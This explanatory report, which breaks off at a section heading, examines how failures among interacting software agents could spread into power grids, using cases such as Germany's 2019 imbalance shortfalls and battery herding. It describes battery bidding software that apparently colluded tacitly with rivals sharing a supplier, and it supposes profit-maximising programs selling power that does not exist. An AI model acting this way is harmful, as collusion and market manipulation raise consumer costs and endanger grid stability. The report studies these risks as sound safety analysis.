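# Can failures among software agents spread into power grids, industry and military systems?

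## How software reaches physical equipment

Computer programs buy and sell electricity, book freight, schedule repairs and adjust machinery, and a growing number of them act on the outputs of someone else's programs. Computer scientists call a program an agent if it carries out some function on its own. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the term to heating controllers and to software that drives cars, and note that it can also include people and organisations. An AI agent, in the narrower current sense, uses a learned model to choose its next steps towards a goal that a person set. The model is usually a large language model, trained on large amounts of text. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents with different owners, each acting on its own and responding to the others.

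Such an ecosystem can fail even when every program in it works as its designer intended. Suppose a thousand trading programs each follow the cautious rule of selling when the price drops by two per cent. A small dip then sets off a thousand sales, which deepen the dip. An engineer who tests one of these programs alone will find nothing wrong with it. Darius and colleagues use the term emergent behaviour for behaviour that nobody can deduce from a system's separate parts, because it arises from their interaction.

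Some researchers claim that a failure among interacting programs can spread into power grids, factories or weapons and end in a catastrophe.

### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The broader argument about groups of AI agents comes mostly from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues published in 2025 with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to act together; conflict; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where their owners or the public need them to compete. Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, so they can miss all three.

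Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, argue that a mistake in a decentralised smart grid, an electricity network in which AI software continually adjusts supply and demand, could black out a wide area and bring society to a complete halt. Their scenario involves four patterns: herding among trading agents (many do the same thing at once because they follow the same signal or rule), tacit collusion over prices, chaotic market movements among agents of different kinds, and forms of communication that the agents develop among themselves. They describe their method as exploratory. They built the scenario by reasoning from published research, and no such failure has yet happened on a real grid. Such reasoning can show that a sequence of failures is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. It can also easily leave out the relay or the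 control-room engineer that would have stopped the sequence halfway.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the mechanism more generally. It covers advanced AI in energy, water, transport and other critical infrastructure, and defines cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a local AI failure spreads into other infrastructure. In a cascade, each part that fails makes others fail. According to the survey, AI changes the paths along which failures can spread. Two utilities with no cable or pipe between them may run the same model or draw on the same data, and a map of their physical connections would not show the link.

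Numbers have to come from expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers, here over three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a collapse of infrastructure that left several countries without power. A blackout across several cities counted as severe, one level lower.

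One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public guide to the study, defines these as risks that come from agents' incentives or from the structure of the system they form, and includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures among them. Multi-agent risks were not among the panel's five most severe. Even assuming that governments and companies would take reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that stayed above 10% under that assumption, so the panel's average for them was between 5% and 10%.

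That is a high figure for five years, but it is not specific to power grids and factories. The experts rated ten kinds of harm together, including lost privacy and damage to democratic norms, so an expert thinking of a financial crash would have used the same scale as one thinking of a blackout. The study also groups utilities with shops and transport, so its ratings of vulnerable sectors do not show how vulnerable electricity is on its own.

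The estimates for this risk come from 109 of the 272 experts, since each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. The researchers also point out in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the 24 percentages can't be added together because the risks overlap.

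In their written comments, the panel's members pictured the danger differently. One thought multi-agent systems were more a catalyst for other risks than a risk themselves. Another, commenting on AI systems with the wrong goals, expected a growing number of narrow agents, some perhaps managing power grids, to cause many smaller economic and social harms. A third feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

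### Four routes into the physical world

Companies usually run two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, orders and invoices. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The final component in OT is the actuator, a device such as a valve, motor, circuit breaker or car charger that turns a signal into physical action.

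A controller usually operates the actuator by comparing a measurement with a set-point, or target value. If the set-point for a tank is 80°C and the sensor reads 76°C, the controller opens the steam valve a little further, then measures and adjusts again. Higher-level software seldom needs to control the valve directly, because it can raise the set-point to 95°C and the controller will adjust the valve to reach the new target.

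An agent can affect physical equipment most directly by sending it a command. For example, a scheduling agent at a water company might decide that a reservoir should fill overnight and instruct the pumping station to start a motor. A person may also carry out an action that software has wrongly recommended. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant has absorbed corrupted documents and recommends an unsafe switching action. The engineer on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

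A program can affect equipment it has no authority to command by changing a price or other incentive that the equipment's owner responds to. A foundry might set its energy software to stop an electric furnace when the hourly price of power passes a set level. If bidding programs on the exchange push the price past that level by mistake, the furnace stops, and so does every other furnace whose owner chose a similar threshold. A security team would find no sign of an attack, because nobody broke into the foundry's network or sent it a false instruction.

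Equipment can also stop because a service it depends on has stopped. The cranes in a container port may be working, but if the booking system fails, the operators do not know which container goes on which lorry, and the cranes stand idle. The dependence can run both ways, since computers need electricity and grid operators need computers. Physicists have modelled mathematically how failures pass back and forth between networks that depend on each other.

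In the last route, people mistake a software failure for an attack. For example, a faulty update could shut down substations near a disputed border during a political crisis. Officials might conclude that the neighbouring state had sabotaged the grid and order a strike in return. The original fault may have been small and easy to repair. Most of the physical harm would come from weapons that no faulty program controlled, and it would depend on whether anyone found the real cause before a commander acted.

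These routes call for different defences. Cutting the cable between an office network and a plant blocks many direct commands, but the plant's managers will still read the electricity price and need the booking system. Software failures can therefore affect a machine even if it isn't connected to the internet.

### Coupling, and the links of the chain

How far a failure travels depends on coupling, which is how strongly and quickly a change in one system changes another. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A loosely coupled system has stocks, delays or alternatives that absorb a disturbance. If a town's water pump fails while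 its water tower holds half a day's supply, engineers have hours to fix the pump, but they have only seconds to respond to a failure in a power grid with no reserve.

Perrow paired coupling with a second property, complexity, by which he meant that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot make out at the time. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems there usually don't escalate. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful its staff are. An agent ecosystem is complex almost by definition, but how tightly it is coupled to machinery varies enormously between industries.

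A firebreak is anything that stops a failure in one system from spreading to the next. It can be a rule, a delay or a person who has to approve an order, and in industrial plants it is often a physical device. An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. For example, it keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. Perrow was wary of relying on added safeguards because each one is another part that can interact with the others.

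For the claim to come true, four things must happen in order. A serious failure must start among the software agents, cross into physical equipment by one of the routes above, and spread well beyond the place where it crossed. People must then fail to recover from it in time, since only a long blackout over a large area would cost anything like $100 billion. A market crash that never reaches physical equipment fails the second condition, and a bad command that ruins only one pump fails the third.

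Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a dangerous failure arises among agents once a year, and that each of the three later links holds one time in ten. Catastrophe would then follow about once in a thousand years, provided that each "one in ten" is the chance given that the earlier links have already held. If the failure that spreads through the grid also knocks out the computers and telephones that repair crews use, recovery fails whenever the failure spreads, and catastrophe would follow about once in a hundred years.

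Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent protections fail for one shared reason. For example, a company's three layers of protection may all depend on one software supplier. Such failures are the main reason to take the claim seriously despite the length of the chain, and they are why the shared models and data that Thapa and colleagues describe matter so much.

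### How a power grid keeps its balance

The electricity grid is the tightly coupled system that comes up most often in this debate. Its wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, shows how closely they match. The standard rate is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand.

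The reason lies in the generators. Turbines in conventional power stations weigh hundreds of tonnes and spin in step with the frequency. When a power station suddenly disconnects, customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first moments the missing energy comes out of the rotation of the machines that remain. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of change is

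df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is generation minus demand, and E is the energy stored in all the rotating machines. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed: to release 2% of their energy, the machines need to slow by only 1%.

If a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy loses 1 gigawatt of generation, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, its frequency falls by about 0.17 Hz per second (50 × 1 / (2 × 150)). At that rate, it would reach 49 Hz in six seconds, too soon for a control-room engineer to diagnose the fault. At 49 Hz, automatic relays in continental Europe begin to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid.

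Grids routinely survive such losses because operators pay for balancing reserves, which are generation, storage or demand that they can call on within seconds or minutes to rebalance supply and demand. The fastest reserves respond automatically to changes in frequency. Reserves have to act faster when the rotating machines store less energy. With 75 gigawatt-seconds instead of 150, the same loss would pull the frequency down twice as fast. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and have no heavy rotating mass, so this stored energy shrinks as they replace turbines, although their owners can program them to imitate its effect.

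Trading software affects the grid through imbalances, the differences between the electricity a party contracted to deliver or use and what it actually delivered or used. If a retailer buys 500 megawatt-hours for a given hour and its customers use 520, it is 20 short. The grid operator makes up the difference from reserves and bills the retailer. Small imbalances occur all the time because forecasts are never perfect, but they mostly cancel out. If a hundred companies each misjudge by about 10 megawatts, independently and in either direction, their combined error will typically be around 100 megawatts. But if all hundred misjudge in the same direction, because they bought the same forecast or their programs follow the same price, the total is about 1,000 megawatts. That equals the output of the lost reactor, although the error usually builds up over minutes, which gives the reserves time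 to respond while any remain.

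## Traders and bidding programs: the German grid in June 2019

On three days in June 2019, electricity companies in Germany had the same financial incentive to sell power they did not have. The grid ran short, and its operators used all their balancing reserves for hours and called on neighbouring countries for more.

### How companies trade power and pay for imbalances

German companies trade much of their electricity in a single auction on the day before delivery. They then correct their positions on the intraday market, where anyone can post an offer to buy or sell and the exchange matches offers immediately. According to *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues, 2026), intraday trading opens at 3 p.m. on the day before delivery, for blocks of an hour, a half-hour or a quarter-hour. Cross-border trading stops an hour before delivery and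 nationwide trading half an hour before. After that, companies can trade only within one of Germany's four grid areas, until five minutes before delivery.

Each company is responsible for a balancing group, which is an account of all the power it buys, sells, generates and supplies. In every quarter-hour, the power going into the account has to equal the power coming out. Imbalance settlement is the billing for any difference, once the meter readings are in. The imbalance price per megawatt-hour depends mainly on what the grid operator paid for the reserves it activated. Most of Europe now uses a single price, which companies with a shortfall pay and companies with a surplus receive.

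A company that delivers more power than it sold can therefore benefit when the whole grid is short. The operator activates expensive reserves, which raises the imbalance price, and the company is paid that price for the surplus that helped cover the shortage. Britain, France and the Netherlands let companies run a surplus deliberately, as Cary and Morstyn (2026) explain in *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders*, but Germany forbids it. Under either rule, companies have a sound financial incentive to avoid a shortfall only if settling it costs more than buying the missing power on the exchange.

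### Selling power that did not exist

Suppose power for a certain quarter-hour costs €400 per megawatt-hour on the exchange shortly before delivery, and a trader expects an imbalance price of €150 (both prices are invented). The trader has no power to sell, but sells 100 megawatts for that quarter-hour, which is 25 megawatt-hours, for €10,000. The trader delivers nothing. If the imbalance price is €150 as expected, the trader pays 25 × €150 = €3,750 and keeps €6,250.

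A retailer whose customers are about to use 25 megawatt-hours more than it bought faces the same prices. It can buy the missing power for €10,000, or do nothing and pay €3,750. The price difference therefore gives some companies a reason to create a shortage and others a reason to leave one uncorrected. The false offer does further damage because the company that buys it believes its needs are covered, when it might otherwise have paid a real power station to raise its output.

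Two companies made sales of this kind, according to *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021), an announcement by Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Shortly before delivery, they offered power that they did not have and did not intend to buy or generate. The exchange price was unusually high, so they could predict that it would exceed the imbalance price. The regulator fined Energi Danmark €200,000 for eight situations and Optimax Energy €175,000 for seven, and both companies could still appeal. It had first examined more than a hundred million items of trading and balancing data and opened proceedings against three companies over 21 situations, according to its *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020).

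On 6, 12 and 25 June, the grid needed more balancing power than the operators held in reserve, according to *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, the federal government's reply to a question in parliament. The government added that enough generating capacity was available at all times. However, too few companies had arranged for the power stations to run.

The regulator's announcements don't give the shortfall in megawatts. The slides *Systembilanzabweichung Juni* (2019) chart the morning of 6 June on a scale that runs up to 11,000 megawatts, which suggests a shortfall of several thousand, or the output of several large reactors. The chart divides the response into layers, starting with an exchange of surpluses and shortages with neighbouring countries, followed by the automatic and manual reserves and by large customers who had agreed to let the operator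 switch them off. The last layer, "other measures", includes reserve power stations, purchases on the exchange and emergency reserves from abroad. Mondo Visione's *REMIT Breach* (2021) reports that the operators activated every balancing reserve for several hours on all three days.

The grid operators told Eriksen and Wettengel (2019), for *German power grid strained at several moments in June, cause unclear*, that frequency had fallen throughout the connected European grid. They called the situation "very tense" and said they had managed it only with the help of European partners. Andreas Jahn, a grid expert at the Regulatory Assistance Project, thought Germany might have had a blackout without those partners. He said this a week after the last shortage, before any investigation was complete.

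A market failure had therefore spread to physical equipment through a price, but it went no further because other countries had spare power. That protection is weaker if neighbouring markets have the same flaw, because traders there might create shortages in the same hour, leaving no country with reserves to share.

### Who was responsible, and whether software was involved

Besides deliberate false sales, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five companies, including Optimax Energy, had failed to manage their balancing groups properly. It objected to forecasts that listed power the companies did not have, and to companies acting on the overall balance of the German grid without considering their own plants' output. The second practice resembles herding, because every company that follows the national balance reacts to the same number. The regulator judged the imbalances too severe to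 be explained by the usual causes, such as power station failures and fluctuating wind and solar output. It did not say how much of the shortage came from manipulation and how much from carelessness.

Nothing in the regulator's announcements shows that algorithms placed the orders. The regulator wrote about companies and their intentions, never about software. Automated trading is common on this market. Schaurecker and colleagues count 240.4 million new or changed orders on the German intraday market in 2021, about 7.6 a second, far more than people could plausibly type in. But that count comes from two years later and does not show who or what placed a particular order in June 2019.

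The case still bears on AI agents because the false sale was profitable whoever made it. A program instructed to maximise trading profit could find the same opportunity by comparing two prices. Its competitors' programs could find it independently and look for it again every quarter-hour. Whether they would then sell power that doesn't exist depends on the limits their owners set, and the German case provides no evidence on that.

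Some experts blamed the rules for creating the opportunity. Claudia Kemfert, an energy economist at the research institute DIW Berlin, told Eriksen and Wettengel that a 2018 regulation could make balancing energy cheaper than power on the ordinary markets. The regulator proposed changes within weeks. BDEW (2019), the energy industry's association, responded to two of them: faster delivery of large customers' meter readings to the grid operators, and changes to the "80% criterion", a surcharge on the imbalance price when operators are using more than 80% of their reserves. Another proposal was to consider terminating the balancing contracts of companies that broke the rules. VKU (2019), which represents municipal utilities, agreed that companies should never profit from dangerous shortages, but wanted the causes established before the regulator imposed rules on the whole market.

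In December 2019, the regulator adopted measures that required companies to manage their balancing groups more carefully and were meant to clear up imbalances more quickly. A higher imbalance price is the most direct remedy. If that price rose to €500 in the example above, the trader would receive €10,000, pay €12,500 and lose €2,500 on the same sale.

### When following the price helps, and when it overshoots

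Belgium's grid operator, Elia, publishes a provisional imbalance price every minute and encourages companies to depart from their schedules when that would bring the grid back into balance. A battery owner who sees a high price can discharge and earn money, and Elia then needs to pay for fewer reserves. But every battery owner sees the same price, so they may all respond at once.

Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated what would happen as more batteries joined in. They replayed the Belgian market of 2023 minute by minute with imaginary batteries added. For each minute, the simulator added the batteries' charging or discharging to the actual imbalance, activated the cheapest reserves from companies' actual bids, and calculated a price. That price reached the batteries two minutes late, as it would in Belgium.

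Each battery followed a simple rule, which engineers call bang-bang control. It discharged at full power when the price was above an upper threshold, charged at full power when the price was below a lower threshold, and did nothing in between. The researchers gave 20% of the capacity to owners indifferent to risk, 60% to moderately cautious owners and 20% to very cautious ones, and set each group's thresholds using prices from 2022. No battery allowed for its own effect on the price or for what the others would do.

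With 200 megawatts of the batteries, Elia's balancing costs fell by about 12.5% and large imbalances became rarer. As the researchers added more, the costs rose again, and from 450 megawatts upward they were higher than with no added batteries. The batteries were overshooting, so Elia had to activate reserves to undo their response.

To see how this happens, suppose the grid is 100 megawatts short, the price reflects only the latest minute, and 300 megawatts of batteries respond to it after a two-minute delay. The high price makes the batteries discharge, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 200 megawatts. They continue for two more minutes because they are still responding to the old price. The low price produced by the surplus then makes them switch to charging, which leaves the grid 400 megawatts short, and the cycle repeats.

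In this example, the shortage averages only 80 megawatts over a quarter-hour, slightly less than if the batteries had done nothing. In the simulation, too, the minute-by-minute imbalances grew as Bruninx and colleagues added batteries, but the 15-minute averages barely changed. Companies pay for imbalances according to the 15-minute average, so their bills do not reflect the swings that the operator has to correct.

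Owners earned less per megawatt as more batteries joined, but they still made money after the total cost to the grid rose above its starting level, so each owner had a reason to continue. Two alternative price formulas that Elia has considered produced a similar pattern. The one that averages the cost of different reserves gave the lowest costs from 300 megawatts upwards, because it produced fewer extreme prices for the batteries to respond to.

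Elia's automatic reserves adjust every four seconds, but the simulated ones adjusted once a minute because imbalance data come at that interval. The simulation also left out reserves that Belgium now shares with its neighbours. More importantly, it calculated costs and megawatts but not frequency, so the 450-megawatt threshold marks the point where the scheme becomes wasteful, not where blackouts begin.

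Data from Great Britain are more favourable. Cary and Morstyn, engineers at Oxford, studied traders who own no power stations and supply no customers but bet on the imbalance price, which is legal in Britain. A trader who expects the grid to be short buys power before delivery, uses none of it, and sells it to the grid at the imbalance price. A power station has probably raised its output to fill the order, so the grid is less short than it would have been.

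For each of 68,823 half-hours from 2021 to 2024, the researchers estimated what would have happened without these traders. They removed the traders' combined position from the grid's actual imbalance, then simulated which power stations the operator would have called on to cover the new imbalance, starting with the cheapest that remained. They ran the calculation twice, once counting all of these traders' imbalances as speculation and once counting only those of traders with no metered power in that half-hour.

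With the speculators, the operator had to balance 16–20% less energy, or 3.1 to 3.9 terawatt-hours less over the four years. Balancing costs were £347–396 million lower. Very large imbalances, above 1,000 megawatt-hours in a half-hour, occurred 0.71% of the time, compared with an estimated 1.21–1.44% without the speculators.

Even so, the speculators' combined bets turned a shortage into a surplus, or the reverse, in 14–25% of half-hours, although they correctly predicted whether the grid would have a shortage or a surplus about 70% of the time. They reduced the imbalance in 57–65% of half-hours and either worsened it or made no difference in the rest. In 2022, one version of the calculation showed that they had raised the operator's costs.

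The result also depends on strong assumptions. Cary and Morstyn assumed that other companies' imbalances would have stayed the same without the speculators, and they ignored limits on how much power transmission lines can carry. A trade can balance supply and demand nationally while overloading a line in Scotland. The energy company Outlook Energy funded the doctoral studentship behind the research, and its staff commented on drafts.

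The two studies are compatible because they cover different behaviour. The British speculators take a position before delivery and cannot trade in the last 15 minutes, so they can't reverse direction every few minutes as the Belgian batteries do. Cary and Morstyn left out batteries that react during delivery because they could not separate those reactions from accidental imbalances. Their half-hourly data would also have hidden swings within the half-hour, just as the 15-minute average does in Belgium.

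The amount of capacity that responds matters too. If the grid is short by I megawatts and batteries totalling R megawatts all discharge, an imbalance of I − R remains. This is smaller than the original one only if

R < 2 × I

With 200 megawatts of batteries, a full response reduces the imbalance in any shortage above 100 megawatts. With 450 megawatts, it does so only in shortages above 225, and anything above 150 already counts as extreme in Belgium's price formula. This is only a rough guide, because the simulated batteries had different thresholds and did not always respond together. In Britain, the speculators' combined position was usually small enough to help. It averaged 123–198 megawatt-hours per half-hour, while the imbalance without them would have averaged 278–291.

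Delay makes the problem of excess capacity worse. In the invented example, the price arrives two minutes late and the batteries can only discharge at full power, so they continue after the shortage has gone. They would stop in time if the price arrived at once and they could adjust gradually. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators could require a more gradual response or penalise batteries that cause large overshoots. They also think that more advanced control programs, which account for other batteries' reactions, could reduce the problem. In this respect, more capable software would make the grid safer if it predicted the other programs' reactions correctly.

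But neither speed nor restraint helps if the price rewards trades that worsen the imbalance. In June 2019, the German price rewarded companies for being short while the whole grid was short. Cary and Morstyn review earlier German research that had identified the same weakness. Just and Weber found in 2015 that imbalance prices between 2009 and 2011 were predictable but poorly linked to exchange prices, and that some companies had exploited this and worsened the imbalances. Koch and Maskos, by contrast, found in 2020 that German traders who reacted to the published state of the grid had reduced its imbalances. Trading in the same market can therefore reduce or worsen imbalances, depending on whether the profitable trade at that moment helps the grid.

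### Shared software and programs with more choices

The simulated Belgian batteries acted together because they responded to the same price, but real batteries may also do so because they run the same program. In Australia's National Electricity Market, batteries bid in an auction every five minutes, and most owners leave the bidding to software from an outside supplier. The owner sets goals and limits, such as how much risk to take, and the program calculates and submits the bids.

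In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) tracked 52 large batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and used public sources to identify the software supplier of 42 of them. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of that capacity. In July 2025, the market operator began publishing more information about how much energy the batteries held. After that, the bid levels of two batteries in the same region had an average correlation of 0.37 if they shared a supplier and 0.23 if they did not. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they moved exactly together.) The difference was much larger for the timing of bid changes, where the correlation was 0.35 with a shared supplier and 0.04 without.

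Two programs with the same forecast could sensibly make similar bids, so similarity alone does not prove that they were avoiding competition. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether each battery's bids maximised its owner's profit. He took power that a battery's program had priced just too high to sell, lowered the price, and recalculated the auction with software that closely reproduces the real one. If the owner would have earned more, the program had held back power against the owner's interest. The test covered 49,481 such changes, nearly all in the energy market, during the evening peak.

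Batteries gave up profitable sales when selling would have lowered the profits of rival companies' batteries that used the same supplier. They behaved as if those rivals' profits counted about as much as their owner's. The effect appeared only where one supplier ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. To check whether the shared software explained this, Eschenbaum repeated the calculation with 500 artificial groups of batteries from other suppliers, matched for number and size. None explained the behaviour as well as the real groups.

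This is real-market evidence for the tacit collusion in Darius and colleagues' smart-grid scenario, although it comes from bids, not the programs' code. The estimated harm is modest and purely financial, at about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year in higher costs for consumers. Eschenbaum examined bids and prices, not grid frequency or power cuts, and found no sign that batteries held back in the markets for frequency reserves, where very little money was at stake in the evening.

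The physical risk comes more from dependence on the bidding software. Tesla's program bids for 14 of the batteries in the study, with a combined output of 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice that of a large nuclear reactor. A faulty update could make them all charge or discharge wrongly at once, even though separate companies own them. Eschenbaum doubts that owners often override the software, because the calculations are so complex and the auctions so frequent. Someone nominally able to stop a failure from spreading may therefore have no time to intervene.

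AI might also destabilise a grid by giving each operator more freedom. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, explored this with a simplified model in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted a game in which some players generate electricity and others, called aggregators, decide how much of it their customers use. Players earn more by cutting their own costs or serving more demand, but everyone incurs a penalty when total supply and demand differ. At each of 1,000 steps, one randomly chosen player may change its decision.

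The player usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one. The probability of choosing option a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

where u(a) is the payoff from that option, the sum runs over every option b that the player can consider, and T controls how strongly the player favours high payoffs. The researchers assumed that AI would let a player consider every possible option, while players without AI could consider only small changes to their current decision. They ran the model 50 times for each mix of players.

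With a few AI-equipped generators and aggregators, the grid moved quickly towards the best total payoff and mostly stayed there. With more of them, it got there faster, but more of the runs then fell into a much worse state. Occasional bad choices caused this drop. Players limited to small changes make small mistakes that the next player can correct, but an AI-equipped player can make a huge mistake, which others may be unable to offset before someone makes another. The researchers also tested AI that acted faster, lost its connection less often or chose the best option more reliably, and none of these caused the drop.

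The result depends partly on how the researchers defined AI. In the harmful case, the AI-equipped players had far more options but were no better at avoiding bad ones, which is a pessimistic assumption about a technology that companies would buy to improve decisions. The general warning is still reasonable. A program that can change a plant's output from minimum to maximum in one step needs tighter limits than one that can adjust it by 2%. Tapia and colleagues recommend such limits, along with human oversight or restricting AI to less critical parts of the grid.

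The paper acknowledges its model's weaknesses. It is a working paper without formal peer review, and it tests only one algorithm. It could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and its version of the game entered the worse state even before the model distinguished players with AI from those without. The model also has no power lines that can overload and no substations that can fail. Its worse state is a lower total payoff for the players, so it cannot show whether a blackout would follow.

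## Devices acting at the same moment: car chargers, batteries and Europe's 2025 trading reform

Electricity trading can disturb the grid even when every company delivers exactly the power it sold. Until October 2025, Europe's main electricity auction sold power in one-hour blocks, so power stations across the continent changed their output together, on the hour. Engineers can see the effect in the grid's frequency, so the evidence doesn't depend on a simulation.

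### Power stations that changed output on the hour

Demand rises and falls smoothly, but an hourly block supplies a constant amount of power. Suppose demand climbs steadily from 60 gigawatts at 6 a.m. to 64 at 7 a.m. and 68 at 8 a.m. (the figures are invented). Power companies schedule the average for each hour, 62 gigawatts and then 66. Just before 7 a.m., the grid is 2 gigawatts short. A moment later it has a 2-gigawatt surplus, and its frequency jumps. With quarter-hour blocks, output rises in steps of 1 gigawatt instead of 4, and the mismatch never exceeds half a gigawatt. Real power stations take time to change their output, which softens the steps but doesn't remove them.

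Europe's day-ahead auction switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks on 1 October 2025. To measure the effect, *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compared second-by-second frequency data for continental Europe from the last three months of 2024 and of 2025. It counted how long the frequency was at least 0.075 Hz away from 50 Hz, because the association of European grid operators regards that as the most that predictable swings should reach. The time spent at least that far above 50 Hz fell by 73%, from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and the time spent at least that far below fell by 51%, from 3.49 hours to 1.70.

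Three months is a short period, and frequency varies a lot from year to year. Large deviations also became much rarer between 2017 and 2018, long before this reform. But the summer of 2025 was relatively bad, with almost 8 hours beyond the 75-millihertz limit from July to September. The next three months had only 2.31 hours, the lowest total for that season in any year since 2015 with usable data. A gradual improvement would not produce such a sudden change, so the reform was probably the main cause.

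Power stations still change their output together, but in smaller steps and more often. Böttcher and colleagues measured the strength of the hourly and quarter-hourly swings within each hour. The level exceeded in only one hour in ten fell by 47% for the hourly swings and rose by 30% for the quarter-hourly ones. Some hourly steps remain because owners of coal and gas plants don't want to pay to start them up for just 15 minutes. They offer several quarter-hours as a single package instead, and many of these packages still begin and end on the hour.

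The grid frequency still dips at 10 p.m. The researchers think that wind farms may be slowing or stopping their turbines to meet night-time noise limits, which begin at that hour in Germany. If so, a noise rule is synchronising machines as the hourly auction did, and changing the auction will not prevent it.

A deviation of 75 millihertz is small compared with the one-hertz drop at which relays in continental Europe start to cut off customers, but it leaves less room for another fault. In January 2019, a technical error in the system that controls the reserves coincided with a large hourly swing. Together, they pushed the frequency so far from its target that about 1.5 gigawatts of demand had to be cut off. Neither involved AI, but the incident shows how an otherwise harmless daily pattern can contribute to a power cut.

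### A dip every minute

Grid frequency also falls slightly at the start of every minute, which trading in blocks of 15 or 60 minutes cannot explain. Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, found this pattern in nine grids, including those of continental Europe, Britain, the eastern and western United States, Australia and South Korea. They averaged the frequency at each second of the minute over a whole hour, so that random fluctuations cancelled out and only changes that recurred every 60 seconds remained. The pattern kept exactly the same period for years, which suggested that some devices were following a clock.

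The researchers looked for those devices on their own campus, Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, which has more than 80 power meters. Every transformer that showed a clear one-minute rhythm fed an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that keeps computers running during a power cut. In one building, they measured the current at the battery and found a short spike every minute, which the manufacturer confirmed was the battery testing itself. They traced the rhythm through two transformers to the campus's connection with the public 110-kilovolt grid.

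Millions of such tests would largely cancel out if each battery ran them at a different second. Many devices set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol, which could explain how batteries that have no contact act together. In two buildings, demand peaked just after the start of each minute, with no drift over more than three months. The battery in the third building came from a different manufacturer. When the researchers switched on the time protocol there, the timing of its tests drifted more than before, by 5 to 7 seconds a day. Its software apparently restarted the one-minute schedule every midnight at a new second. Accurate clocks therefore synchronise devices only if programmers also tie the task to a particular moment, such as the start of the minute.

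Evidence from Mallorca supports the battery explanation. The island's frequency showed no one-minute pattern in late 2019 but a clear one in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries there. But the researchers traced the pattern to particular batteries on only one campus, and they don't rule out other sources. A smart oven, which also sets its clock over the internet, drew power in regular spikes. Turbines in hydroelectric plants may amplify the pattern because they tend to oscillate about once a minute.

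The pattern is strongest in the Nordic grid, where its amplitude regularly exceeded 10 millihertz in data that run to 2020. The power behind such an oscillation is surprisingly small. If the frequency swings smoothly by an amount a to either side of its average over a period T, the power imbalance swings by about

P = 4π × E × a / (f₀ × T)

where E and f₀ again stand for the stored energy and the normal frequency. For the earlier example grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds, a swing of 10 millihertz every 60 seconds requires only about 6 megawatts, less than 1% of the output of a large reactor. (The formula ignores the reserves and any amplification by turbines.)

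Such a small imbalance still matters in the Nordic countries because their fastest reserves respond to every deviation, so they react to the battery tests all day. The same software can also disturb a grid more as the energy stored in its heavy spinning machines shrinks. In Britain, the power swing behind the pattern stayed about the same over the years, but the frequency swing grew because fewer of these machines were turning.

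Manufacturers could fix the problem cheaply by having each battery run its test at a random second. None of these batteries used AI or communicated with the others, and each test made sense on its own. AI agents could also act in unison if their developers set them all to check a price or start a task at the beginning of the minute.

### How a response to the price can grow

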